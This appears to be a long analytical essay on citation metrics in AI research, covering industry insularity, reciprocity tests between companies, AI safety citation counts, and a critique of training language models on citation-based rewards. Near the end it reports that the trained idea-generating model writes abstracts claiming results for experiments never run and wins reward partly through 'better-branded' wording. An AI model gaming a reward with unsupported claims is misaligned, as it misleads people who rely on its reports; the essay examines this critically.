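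They report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages appear to be each group's h-index for the five years divided by its number of papers (570/4,801, 893/25,190 and 380/19,820). The medians are a fairer comparison, because this method gives each group a different threshold. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while one with public or non-profit funding needed 893. The method also gives larger groups lower percentages, because an h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers.

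Funding type only weakly predicts how many citations an individual paper will get. Gnewuch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. Squaring that correlation shows that funding accounts for about 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% they report. They also attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which compares how spread out groups are and doesn't produce a correlation.

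To measure whether AI researchers prefer one kind of paper, they introduce the Citation Preference Ratio:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations the group received / (all citations × the group's share of papers)

If a group wrote 10% of the papers, we would expect it to receive 100 of 1,000 citations. If it received 150, its ratio of actual to expected citations is 1.5. This equals the group's average citations per paper divided by the average for all papers. A ratio above 1 therefore shows that a group's papers are cited more than average, but the cause could be their quality, subject or age.

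Among citations from AI papers, the ratio for industry-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio than industry-funded ones until 2022, which is odd because the means in the table would give ratios of about 2.3 for industry-funded papers and 0.4 for unfunded ones. Perhaps the ratio includes citations to many older papers for which Scopus has no funding information.

### Whether industry-funded research is unusually insular

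A group of papers is insular if it cites its own group more than other groups cite it. Gnewuch and colleagues measure this with relative citational prominence, which they adapted from a study of citations between academic fields. For industry-funded papers citing each other, the formula is:

relative citational prominence = share of industry-funded papers' citations that go to industry-funded papers − average of this share across all three groups

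The result was two percentage points. The average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, which makes the difference look smaller. For example, if industry-funded papers give 15% of their citations to industry-funded papers and each of the other two groups gives them 12%, the average is 13%. The score is then 2 points, although industry-funded papers are 3 points above the other groups.

The title refers to "greater insularity", but the other two groups had higher scores for citing themselves. Only about 15% of the references in industry-funded papers in 2022 were to other industry-funded papers, although the abstract describes industry-funded research as "citing predominantly other industry-funded papers".

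The abstract's claim that industry-funded research is becoming more insular is also doubtful. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references going to industry-funded papers grew by 41% in industry-funded papers, 44% in papers with other funding and 39% in unfunded papers. When shares grow at about the same rate, the percentage-point gaps between them also grow, even if no group has a stronger preference than before.

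However, percentage points may understate the insularity of a small group. In the example, industry-funded papers give their own group 15% of their citations, 25% more than the 12% it gets from each of the other groups. A large group that gives itself 56% of its citations and gets 50% of each other group's would score 4 points, twice as much as the industry-funded papers, but its own share would be only 12% higher than the others'. Measured by this relative difference, industry-funded research might still be the most insular, but checking would require the shares behind all the scores.

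The formula also counts authors' citations to their own earlier papers. If a team had company funding for two successive papers and cited the first in the second, that citation would add to the insularity of industry-funded research. Three such citations per hundred would be enough to produce the whole 3-point gap in the example, if the other groups had no self-citations to industry-funded papers.

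### Papers by company employees

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, looking at where authors worked instead of who funded them. They found that teams of only company researchers cited other such teams disproportionately, which they call an "industry bubble". They report that academic teams had a weaker preference for citing other academic teams.

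Their formula makes this contrast look larger than it is. For industry teams, they take the share of citations going to industry papers and subtract the same share for all papers. They then subtract the corresponding difference for citations to academic papers. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are no mixed teams, and that academic papers make 90% of all citations:

| Citing papers | Share going to academic papers | Share going to industry papers |
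|---|---|---|
| Academic | 90% | 10% |
| Industry | 80% | 20% |
| All | 89% | 11% |

The industry teams' excess is (20 − 11) − (80 − 89) = 18 points. The academic teams' excess is (90 − 89) − (10 − 11) = 2 points. Yet each group cites papers from its own sector 10 points more than the other group does. Academic teams score lower only because the formula compares both groups with an average made up mostly of academic teams. The real data include mixed teams, so some of the contrast may be genuine, but the formula would produce a contrast even if both groups favoured themselves equally.

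Both studies treat industry as a single group, so their results don't separate companies citing themselves from companies citing each other. An "industry bubble" could consist largely of Google researchers citing Google papers. A few companies probably dominate the results, since Google, Microsoft and Facebook received almost 80% of all citations to company papers in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023).

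### Why companies might cite each other without favouritism

Many company papers describe tools that other researchers use. Gnewuch and colleagues mention PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning that came from Meta. Researchers who use the library will often cite the paper that introduced it, whoever employs them.

Companies also build on each other's methods. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced the innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models. The models used Google's innovations most often and OpenAI's about a third as often. Google's include the Transformer, the design on which most modern language models are based, so any company that trains a language model has good reason to cite Google.

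*Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) found that papers written entirely by company researchers received an average of 23 citations from other papers at the same five conferences, compared with 10 for academic papers. The ten most cited papers introduced widely used network designs, algorithms and datasets. But five were purely academic and only two purely industrial, so useful tools don't by themselves explain why company papers had the higher average.

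Kotseruba and colleagues tested two other explanations. They ruled out code as the cause because companies and universities released it for about the same proportion of their papers. That conclusion goes too far, because other researchers may still have used the companies' code more. They also checked whether authors tended to cite industry papers after related papers had done so, by comparing the actual order of events with random orders. The difference was small, so copying from other papers' reference lists probably explains little of the gap.

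A paper that cites a company's model does not necessarily use it. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) covers half a million papers from across the sciences and reports that most of those discussing foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) do not deploy them. AI researchers may well use these models more often than other scientists do.

Competition can produce mutual citation too. A company that introduces a language model usually compares it with rival models and cites the reports that describe them. If its rivals do the same, the companies will cite each other without doing so as a favour.

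Shared subjects are another likely cause. More than half of the industry-funded papers that Gnewuch and colleagues studied were about language or computer vision. Neither they nor Liang and colleagues limited their comparisons to papers on the same topic when they measured insularity.

### How to test for reciprocity between companies

The formula for an author's excess reciprocity also works for organisations, since Squartini and colleagues designed it for networks of any kind. One could apply it to AI companies as follows:

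1. Assign each paper to the organisations where its authors worked when they wrote it.
2. Count how often each company has cited each of the others, leaving out citations between papers that share an author.
3. For each pair of companies, take the smaller of the two counts as the number of citations reciprocated in each direction.
4. Build a null model by randomly swapping citations between papers on the same narrow topic and from about the same time. Then calculate the share of citations that would be reciprocated in these randomised networks.
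5. Compare the actual share with the expected one.

Citations within a company need a separate test, because a company can't reciprocate with itself. One could compare how often the company's researchers cite its papers with how often outsiders writing on the same topics cite them.

Suppose that company L exchanges citations with three others. All the numbers are invented.

| Company | Citations to L | Citations from L | L's reciprocated citations |
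|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1,100 | 350 | 350 |
| N | 700 | 250 | 250 |
| P | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,100 | 800 |

L reciprocated 800 of the 2,000 citations it received, or 40%. If the null model predicts 35% because the companies work on similar topics, L's excess reciprocity is (0.40 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.08. L reciprocated 100 more citations than the 700 expected.

The result depends heavily on how narrowly the null model defines a topic. If the null model allowed swaps across all of AI, it might predict only 25%, which would raise the excess to 0.20 and suggest a strong habit of reciprocation. If it allowed swaps only between papers on the same kind of language model, it might predict 45%, and the excess would be −0.09, which would suggest no such habit.

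How unusual a share of 40% is also depends on how much the randomised networks vary. It is unlikely to be chance if nearly all of them give shares between 34% and 36%, but unremarkable if their shares range from 29% to 41%.

Running the same test on leading universities would help. If Stanford and Berkeley also had an excess of about 0.08, there would be no reason to think companies behave differently. But even if companies reciprocated much more than universities, they might just be comparing their models with each other's more often. Sorting citations by purpose could separate these comparisons from passing mentions.

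*Optimal estimators and tests for reciprocal effects* (2026) describes a statistical test for reciprocity and applies it to six citation networks of statisticians. It finds significant reciprocity in five of them and suggests that the effect may take more than a year to appear fully, so a test of AI companies would have to cover several years. These networks connect individual researchers, so companies may differ.

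Over several years, though, companies also merge. Google's research group Google Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023, although Google's parent company had already owned DeepMind for years. Cottier and colleagues treat DeepMind as separate from Google because it used to operate quite independently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) combines the two, so citations between Google and DeepMind would count as internal there but as citations between companies in Cottier and colleagues' analysis.

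### Joint papers and changes of employer

Joint papers can make it look as if companies are exchanging citations when they are not, as they can with individual authors. If companies L and M write a paper together and other teams at both companies later cite it, each company appears to have cited the other.

Strauss and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. But dividing credit doesn't eliminate the false exchange, so one should also repeat the test without joint papers. For companies alone, this would remove few papers, since only 3.6% of the 66,175 papers that Cottier and colleagues studied involved more than one of the companies they selected.

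Leaving out joint papers would matter more in a comparison that includes universities. In computer vision, Kotseruba and colleagues found that mixed teams from companies and universities wrote 15% of papers in 2010 and 37% in 2019. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) found that papers written jointly by Big Tech and university researchers were the most cited group. Among the AI preprints in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), mixed teams grew from about 5.3 authors in 2021 to 6.4 in 2025.

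Citations between companies can also result from researchers changing jobs. If someone moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and cites their own earlier work, the citation looks like Anthropic citing OpenAI. Step 2 removes these self-citations, but not citations to former colleagues' papers, which the researcher may cite just because they know them well. If people move in both directions, the companies will seem to exchange citations.

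Databases can also assign a paper to the wrong employer. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly papers, credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of AlexNet, a famous 2012 paper on image recognition. One of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, had since moved to OpenAI, but the original paper had no company affiliation. The reprint's 18,199 citations could have badly distorted OpenAI's results, so Cottier and colleagues removed it by hand.

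### Reports missing from citation databases

AI companies publish some of their most influential work only on their own websites, and citation databases often miss it. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex. They collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites to fill the gaps, but still missed about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions. All the OpenAI research they did count had 17,709 citations.

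OpenAlex may include a paper without linking it to the company. Cottier and colleagues found 236 works whose affiliation text mentioned OpenAI, but OpenAlex had linked only 81 works to the company. They added 82 more by hand, which raised OpenAI's citations from about 13,000 to 20,000.

Citation counts can also be incomplete. For papers that Cottier and colleagues could match in both the OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar databases, OpenAlex recorded 4.2 times fewer citations than Semantic Scholar for OpenAI's papers and 1.6 times fewer for IBM's. OpenAI would therefore look much less cited relative to IBM in OpenAlex than in Semantic Scholar. The researchers could not tell which database was more accurate.

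Missing reports are especially harmful to a test of reciprocity, because the citations they make are missing too. If a database contained none of Anthropic's papers, Anthropic would seem never to cite another company, however often it did. Anyone running the test would have to collect the companies' reports and extract their references.

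## Citation counts in AI safety research

AI safety research is, broadly, work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. Many of its researchers live in the same few cities and move between the same companies and non-profits, so they probably cite each other often. But nobody seems to have measured how often they return each other's citations. The available evidence is mostly citation totals, which don't show who cited the papers, and studies of co-authorship.

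### Who uses citation counts

The most detailed public data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its online almanac gives the average number of citations per AI safety article for the countries, universities and companies that publish the most. The table covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The last column is calculated from ETO's separate figures for top-cited articles, which are the most cited tenth from each year.

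| Organisation | Articles | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Citations per remaining article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 119 | 33 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 | 26 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 | 28 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 93 | 25 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 22 |

Google's articles average 199.5 citations, more than twice Carnegie Mellon's average. A third of Google's articles are among the top-cited ones, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's, and that third supplies almost 90% of Google's citations. The remaining articles average 33 citations for Google and 24 for Carnegie Mellon, so Google's overall average is a poor guide to how often its ordinary articles are cited.

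The averages include self-citations and co-author citations. An article with authors at Google and Stanford counts in full for both. Older articles have also had more time to be cited. Indian articles average 13 citations and American articles average 48, but India's output grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, so most of its articles are recent. American output grew by 66%. The gap would probably be smaller among articles of the same age.

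ETO's earlier post *Still a drop in the bucket* reported that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Safety researchers citing each other probably can't explain all of these citations. The data covered about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. If all the citations had come from those articles, each would have had to cite 28 of the others on average, which would fill most of an ordinary reference list. Later safety articles supplied some of the citations, but a good share must have come from other fields.

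Strauss and colleagues measure "impact" by citations. In their data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six American universities they studied. After accounting for topic, they estimate that a company paper has up to about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 1 to 2% for a university paper. They conclude that a few companies now drive the research agenda, and they argue for giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI systems. Their argument for access rests on both citations and the topics the companies neglect.

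MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, uses citation counts in its advertising. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an "org h-index" of 37. The earlier *Apply to MATS 9.0* listed 115 papers, 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32. An organisation's h-index is calculated as if one person had written all its papers, so it tends to rise as fellows join, even if their work is no better than their predecessors'.

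Nothing in these totals suggests that anyone is directing citations to raise the h-index. Dividing the citations by the square of the h-index gives 5.4. Evdaimon and colleagues, who treat low values as a warning sign, found a median of 4.1 for individual authors. But the totals don't show how many citations came from other fellows, mentors or mentors' colleagues. Mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among other places, so the same paper may count towards the totals of MATS, a company and a university.

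MATS apparently evaluates people by measures other than citations. When it analyzed its alumni, it looked at whether they had published anything, had a paper at a leading conference, received funding or worked in AI safety. For applicants to its empirical track in 2026, it combined scores for research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). Citations would be a poor guide to these applicants because most have few publications, and those are recent.

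It is unclear whether funders of AI safety research consider citation counts when they award grants. MATS and ETO publish figures that funders could easily use, but neither organisation describes a funder doing so. In the documented cases, people have used citation counts to describe the field, to argue about who influences it, and to advertise, but not to decide whether a particular safety result is correct.

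### How the definition changes the numbers

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of AI safety projects as those that aim to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find the definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field often talk about their work. Anyone who counts citations in AI safety has to decide which projects belong to the field, and that decision can change which organisations rank highest.

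ETO deliberately defined AI safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems work as intended in the real world with minimal side effects. Work on a car's ability to recognise pedestrians in fog would fit, and so would work on bias in credit scoring. Research agendas and studies of AI safety research itself ordinarily don't count, and policy research is less likely to count. Staff labelled some articles by hand, used them to develop simple rules such as keyword searches, and kept only the rules whose matches were right at least 74% of the time. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set. ETO says its numbers "should be read as estimates".

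The estimates have changed considerably between releases. In the earlier post, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The almanac now lists 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total. Moving the period forward by a year should have raised the number, because 2024 should have added more articles than dropping 2018 removed. The fall suggests that the database or the classifier changed, so it is not good evidence that American researchers are losing ground.

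The definition also affects which companies seem most important. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data include IBM, Tencent and the engineering firm Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which Strauss and colleagues place near the top. Both results could be right, because ETO ranks companies by number of articles and covers all kinds of AI. Strauss and colleagues rank by total citations, cover only generative AI, and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

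Three other studies each drew the boundary differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for keywords and had a language model check the matches. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, extended a collection of peer-reviewed safety papers with work from 35 labs and individual researchers. *What holds AI safety together?* used 200 papers hand-picked to represent what people in the field regard as its canon.

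| Study | What it includes as AI safety | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Articles that a classifier matches to a broad definition | About 56,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers with safety keywords, including 609 that also have ethics keywords | 3,483 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | A peer-reviewed collection plus papers from 35 labs and researchers | 1,780 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability papers on generative AI from 11 organisations | 1,178 |
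| *What holds AI safety together?* | Papers picked by hand | 200 |

A tight circle of researchers could dominate the smallest of these sets and go unnoticed in the largest. Suppose 1,000 papers by one circle each receive 20 citations from the other papers in the group. The pattern would be easy to notice in a study of those papers, but the 20,000 citations would raise the average across 56,000 articles by less than 0.4. Conversely, someone who collects papers by starting from well-known labs will tend to find a field centred on those labs.

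### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. They labelled papers and authors by the keywords in their papers. They linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the data, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that are between people from the same group. It was 83.1% overall. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but the three fit together if there are only two groups. For every 1,000 collaborations, they imply:

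| Collaboration | Number |
|---|---|
| Between two safety researchers | 469 |
| Between two ethics researchers | 362 |
| Between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher | 169 |

Each of the 169 mixed collaborations counts once in the overall figure but lowers the percentages for both groups. If people in this network chose collaborators at random, about 51% of collaborations would be within a group, so the observed 83.1% indicates real separation.

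However, the network apparently had a third group. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the 4,564 authors as mixed because their papers had both safety and ethics keywords. Since the three percentages fit a network of two groups almost exactly, the calculation must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each to one of the two groups. If it excluded them, the 83.1% covers fewer than half of the authors and leaves out the people most likely to connect the two fields.

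The labeling method also produces some of the agreement between co-authors, because two people who wrote all their papers together necessarily have the same keywords and therefore the same label. One of Roytburg and Miller's null models shuffles the labels at random, which removes this built-in agreement and makes the real network look more unusual than it is.

They also report that contact between the two fields depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the share was 52.9% even when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. For the top 5%, the shares were 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few authors having far more collaborators than everyone else, not from the divide between safety and ethics.

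Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations, which they consider noisy and an imperfect sign of how other researchers receive a work. Citations also run in only one direction, which makes it harder to measure the distance between communities. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship misses influence between people who never work together. They don't measure in-group citation in AI safety, but their results are a reason to expect it, because co-authors in other fields cite each other more than people with similar interests do.

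The study of 200 hand-picked papers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were more insular than universities and non-profits, although they had produced the most papers per institution. Yet the network's assortativity, apparently a measure of how much institutions prefer partners of their own type, was only 0.087. A value of 0 means no preference, and 1 means institutions work only with their own type. The field could therefore look closed or open depending on whether one studies particular companies or the whole network.

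### Whether the field is too insular

Some critics think AI safety researchers rely too much on each other's judgement. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community whose members share moral commitments as well as methods. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join through a reading group, learn from the forums which problems matter, and later write papers for the same audience. This could easily lead to in-group citation, but the study doesn't estimate how common it is.

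Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar case in the press, although the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field. In the article, natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, tend to "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

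Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closest to measuring whom safety researchers refer to. They had a language model score 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers by how much they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. It classified 95.4% of them as "disengaged". That category includes any paper that doesn't seriously discuss the other field, so a paper on a narrow technical problem would count as disengaged even if no ethics research was relevant to it.

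Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores for 272 papers. Their agreement with the model was modest at first and improved after they read its explanations and changed some of their own scores, so their final scores aren't fully independent of the model's. The study also found that safety was less insular than ethics by one measure, as 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics research, compared with 75% of ethics papers that never referred to safety research.

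Defenders can reply that researchers in a small new field have to cite one another. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". If hardly anyone else was working on a problem, there was little outside work to cite. Speed also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. People who want quick comments will send drafts to people they know, who will then know the work when they write their own papers.

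This reply is convincing for the early years and for narrow subjects such as whether AI systems scheme against their developers, but less so for the field as a whole, which is no longer small. ETO found that the number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, though its definition includes much work by people with no connection to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

The reply also fails wherever relevant outside work existed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, learn people's values and make benchmarks reliable. They also share some techniques. If interpretability researchers do reinvent published methods, the size of their field does not excuse failing to cite the originals.

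One could test this by comparing how often safety papers cite earlier work from inside and outside the community. For each safety paper, the earlier papers should be similar in age and address nearly the same problem. If safety researchers cited 30% of the inside papers and 10% of the outside ones, the small size of the field couldn't explain the gap, because the outside work would have been available and just as relevant. But the researchers might not have known about the outside papers.

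Citation records miss some of the exchange of ideas among AI safety researchers. Many of them publish on the forum LessWrong, at least initially. In a 2023 post there, according to Transformer, Krueger listed reasons that researchers outside academia gave for avoiding traditional venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." If two such people develop an idea in conversation and forum comments, a citation database may have no record of it.

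### What a high count says about a safety result

If many of a paper's citations come from independent authors who use its method, that is some evidence that the method is useful, but not necessarily for safety. For example, anyone who trains a language model might have reason to cite OpenAI's paper on training such models to follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues point out that research of this kind helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Citations of the OpenAI paper show that it influenced how people build AI systems, but not how much harm it prevented.

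Citations are weaker evidence that a result is correct, because authors rarely repeat an experiment before citing it. This is a particular problem for claims that something will not happen. If a team tries 1,000 times to make a model give dangerous instructions and never succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule for zero failures. Even a thousand citations wouldn't lower that limit, but 9,000 further unsuccessful attempts by another team would lower it to about 0.03%, provided that the attempts resembled what real attackers would do.

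In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study (a deliberate attempt to make a system fail) of its main claim. Four of the papers were about learning from human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie argues that even the upper limit shows that independent verification is uncommon.

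The pilot is weaker evidence than that suggests. A paper can only cite checks done before its publication, and most replications come later, so finding them requires searching the papers that cite it. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and without a comparison group the pilot can't show that alignment research does worse than the rest of AI. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way. Encouragingly, nine of the ten papers in the pilot seriously discussed their own limitations or remaining risks.

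Navaie proposes that researchers who make a major safety claim commission at least one independent team to try to break it, and publish the critique alongside the paper. Navaie also wants researchers to register their plans in advance, report failures, and release enough code and data for others to check the work, with exceptions for dangerous information. These checks take far more work than looking up a citation count, so they are most practical for claims that other people will rely on, such as a claim that a model is safe to release.

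Breaking down the citation count itself is cheaper. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) describes a free tool that divides a researcher's citations according to how closely the citing authors are connected to that researcher. One could combine such a breakdown with the purpose of each citation and a search for replications. The following example uses two invented safety papers:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
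|---|---|---|
| Citations | 300 | 60 |
| From past co-authors or the same organisation | 180 | 10 |
| From papers that use the method | 40 | 30 |
| Independent attempts to repeat the result | 0 | 3, of which 2 succeeded |

Paper A has five times as many citations, but paper B's result has better evidence. The failed replication is also useful because it may show when the method stops working. Paper A's result may still be correct, and its 180 in-group citations may all be relevant, but none of its 300 citations comes from an independent attempt to repeat the result.

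A replication is also less informative if it comes from the authors' friends. Ideally, the people who repeat a safety experiment should not have published with the original team or share an employer or main funder with it. That may rule out many of the best-qualified people, because a few donors support many of the field's non-profits and researchers often move between the same organisations.

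## Training a model to pick the more cited of two papers

A model trained on citation counts may be given only which of two papers has more citations, while a person comparing them can also look up who cited each. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues used citation counts to train a language model to judge research, then used that model to train another to propose research ideas. They posted the work in March 2026 and later revised it, with slightly more data and better results.

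The paper defines "scientific taste" as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and potential impact as the citations a paper would collect on average in the long run. Its method is called reinforcement learning from community feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here the scores depend on citations, so the "community" is everyone who cites a paper, including its authors and their friends.

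### Making the pairs

Tong and colleagues found citation counts for 2.3 million papers on arXiv and kept the 2.1 million published through 2024. They paired papers from the same arXiv subcategory with similar publication dates and labelled the more cited paper as preferred. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would exclude a pair with 100 and 75 citations because the difference is only 25% of the higher count.

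This gave 720,341 training pairs, which together with several test sets make up SciJudgeBench. About 83% of the pairs are in physics and 10% in computer science. The same paper can appear in more than one pair.

Matching papers by date and subcategory stops one from winning just because it has had longer to collect citations or because researchers in its field write long reference lists. But Tong and colleagues don't describe removing self-citations or co-author citations. In-group citations probably make up a sizeable part of many of these counts, as they do in the Physical Review journals.

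### Rewarding the judge

The model they trained on these pairs, Scientific Judge, receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, with a prompt to name the one with the higher citation count. It writes out some reasoning and ends with A or B. It gets a reward of 1 for naming the more cited paper and 0 for naming the other.

For each pair, the judge writes eight answers. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for all eight:

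advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If six of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of about 0.58 and a wrong one about −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight answers name the same paper, they all have an advantage of zero, so the pair does not contribute to the judge's training.

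The reward depends only on the final letter, not on the reasoning, so the model can learn to use any clue that helps predict citations, whether it is a useful method, a fashionable topic or the name of a famous company's product.

### How well the judge predicts citations

The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. These gaps are wider than in training, so the pairs should be easier on average. Tong and colleagues showed the judge each pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the judge picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

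The table shows the results for the judge with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

In the main test, the trained judge beat all the general-purpose models it was compared with, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Training also raised its score from 69.6% to 81.4% on pairs published after its base model was released, so it was not just recalling famous papers from its original training.

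Some of the improvement may come from answering more consistently rather than judging papers better. The smallest model in the study scored 1.6% on the peer-review test before training and 73.7% afterwards. A score that far below 25% suggests that it usually chose the same position, whichever paper was there, so learning to ignore the order would by itself have helped it a lot. The 30-billion-parameter model started from a much higher score, so consistency probably explains less of its improvement, but it could still explain some.

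### From verdicts to research ideas

The second model, Scientific Thinker, learns from the judge's verdicts:

1. The thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025.
2. It writes eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract.
3. The judge compares the ideas. Its prompt asks which "paper" has the higher citation count, assuming that both came out at the same time.
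4. Ideas that do better in these comparisons earn higher rewards, and training makes similar ideas more likely.

The judge is thus a reward model, meaning that its scores are used to train another model. For this step, Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters and an accuracy of 77.3% on the main test.

They then compared the 30-billion-parameter thinker's ideas with those of the same model before this training. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea was better, and the trained thinker won 81.5% of the time. For follow-ups to papers published after those in its training set, it won 83.0% of the time.

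In these votes too, the models picked the idea they predicted would get more citations. On pairs of real papers in SciJudgeBench, the three models' majority vote picked the more cited paper 84.4% of the time, so their votes are informative. But nobody had carried out the thinker's ideas, and a prediction of how often a study would be cited doesn't show that the study would work.

Most of the improvement also didn't require citation labels. When Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model without any citation training as the reward model, the thinker still won 73.0% of comparisons. If we take 50% as no improvement, this accounts for 23 of the 31.5 percentage points gained. The citation-trained judge added the other 8.5 points, or 12.5 points for the later papers. Any bias in the citation labels could have affected only this added improvement.

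The thinker can also earn rewards through wording. One of its ideas was to reward a reasoning model for exploring solutions it is uncertain about. The abstract reports that the method "achieves a dual improvement", although nobody had run the experiment. Gemini 3 Pro preferred this idea partly because it was "better-branded". The untrained model also invented results, so the problem did not start with training. But the judge was trained on abstracts of completed research, where a claimed result is usually based on some work, and it can't check whether the thinker's claims are based on any.

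### How in-group citations change a label

Suppose papers X and Y are in the same subcategory and came out in the same month. X has 20 citations, all from independent readers. Y has 12 from independent readers, plus some from its authors' circle.

| In-group citations to Y | Y's total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | X preferred |
| 5 | 17 | None, because the gap is too small |
| 17 | 29 | Y preferred |

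A few in-group citations remove the pair from the data, but reversing the label takes 17. For two papers with 1,000 and 600 citations, it would take 829. The minimum gap offers some protection, especially for highly cited papers. Once the label favors Y, extra citations make no difference to this pair. In systems that use citation counts as rewards, they could keep raising Y's score. But an inflated count can change the label of every pair that includes Y.

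Matching by field and date doesn't prevent any of this, because X and Y already match. Researchers who cite each other usually work in the same field, and often in the same subcategory. Matching removes differences between fields, so differences between groups within a field account for more of the remaining variation in citation counts.

The reversed label is still literally correct, since Y does have more citations. It is misleading only if we want to know which paper independent readers would have cited more. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 720,341 labels would point the other way without in-group citations.

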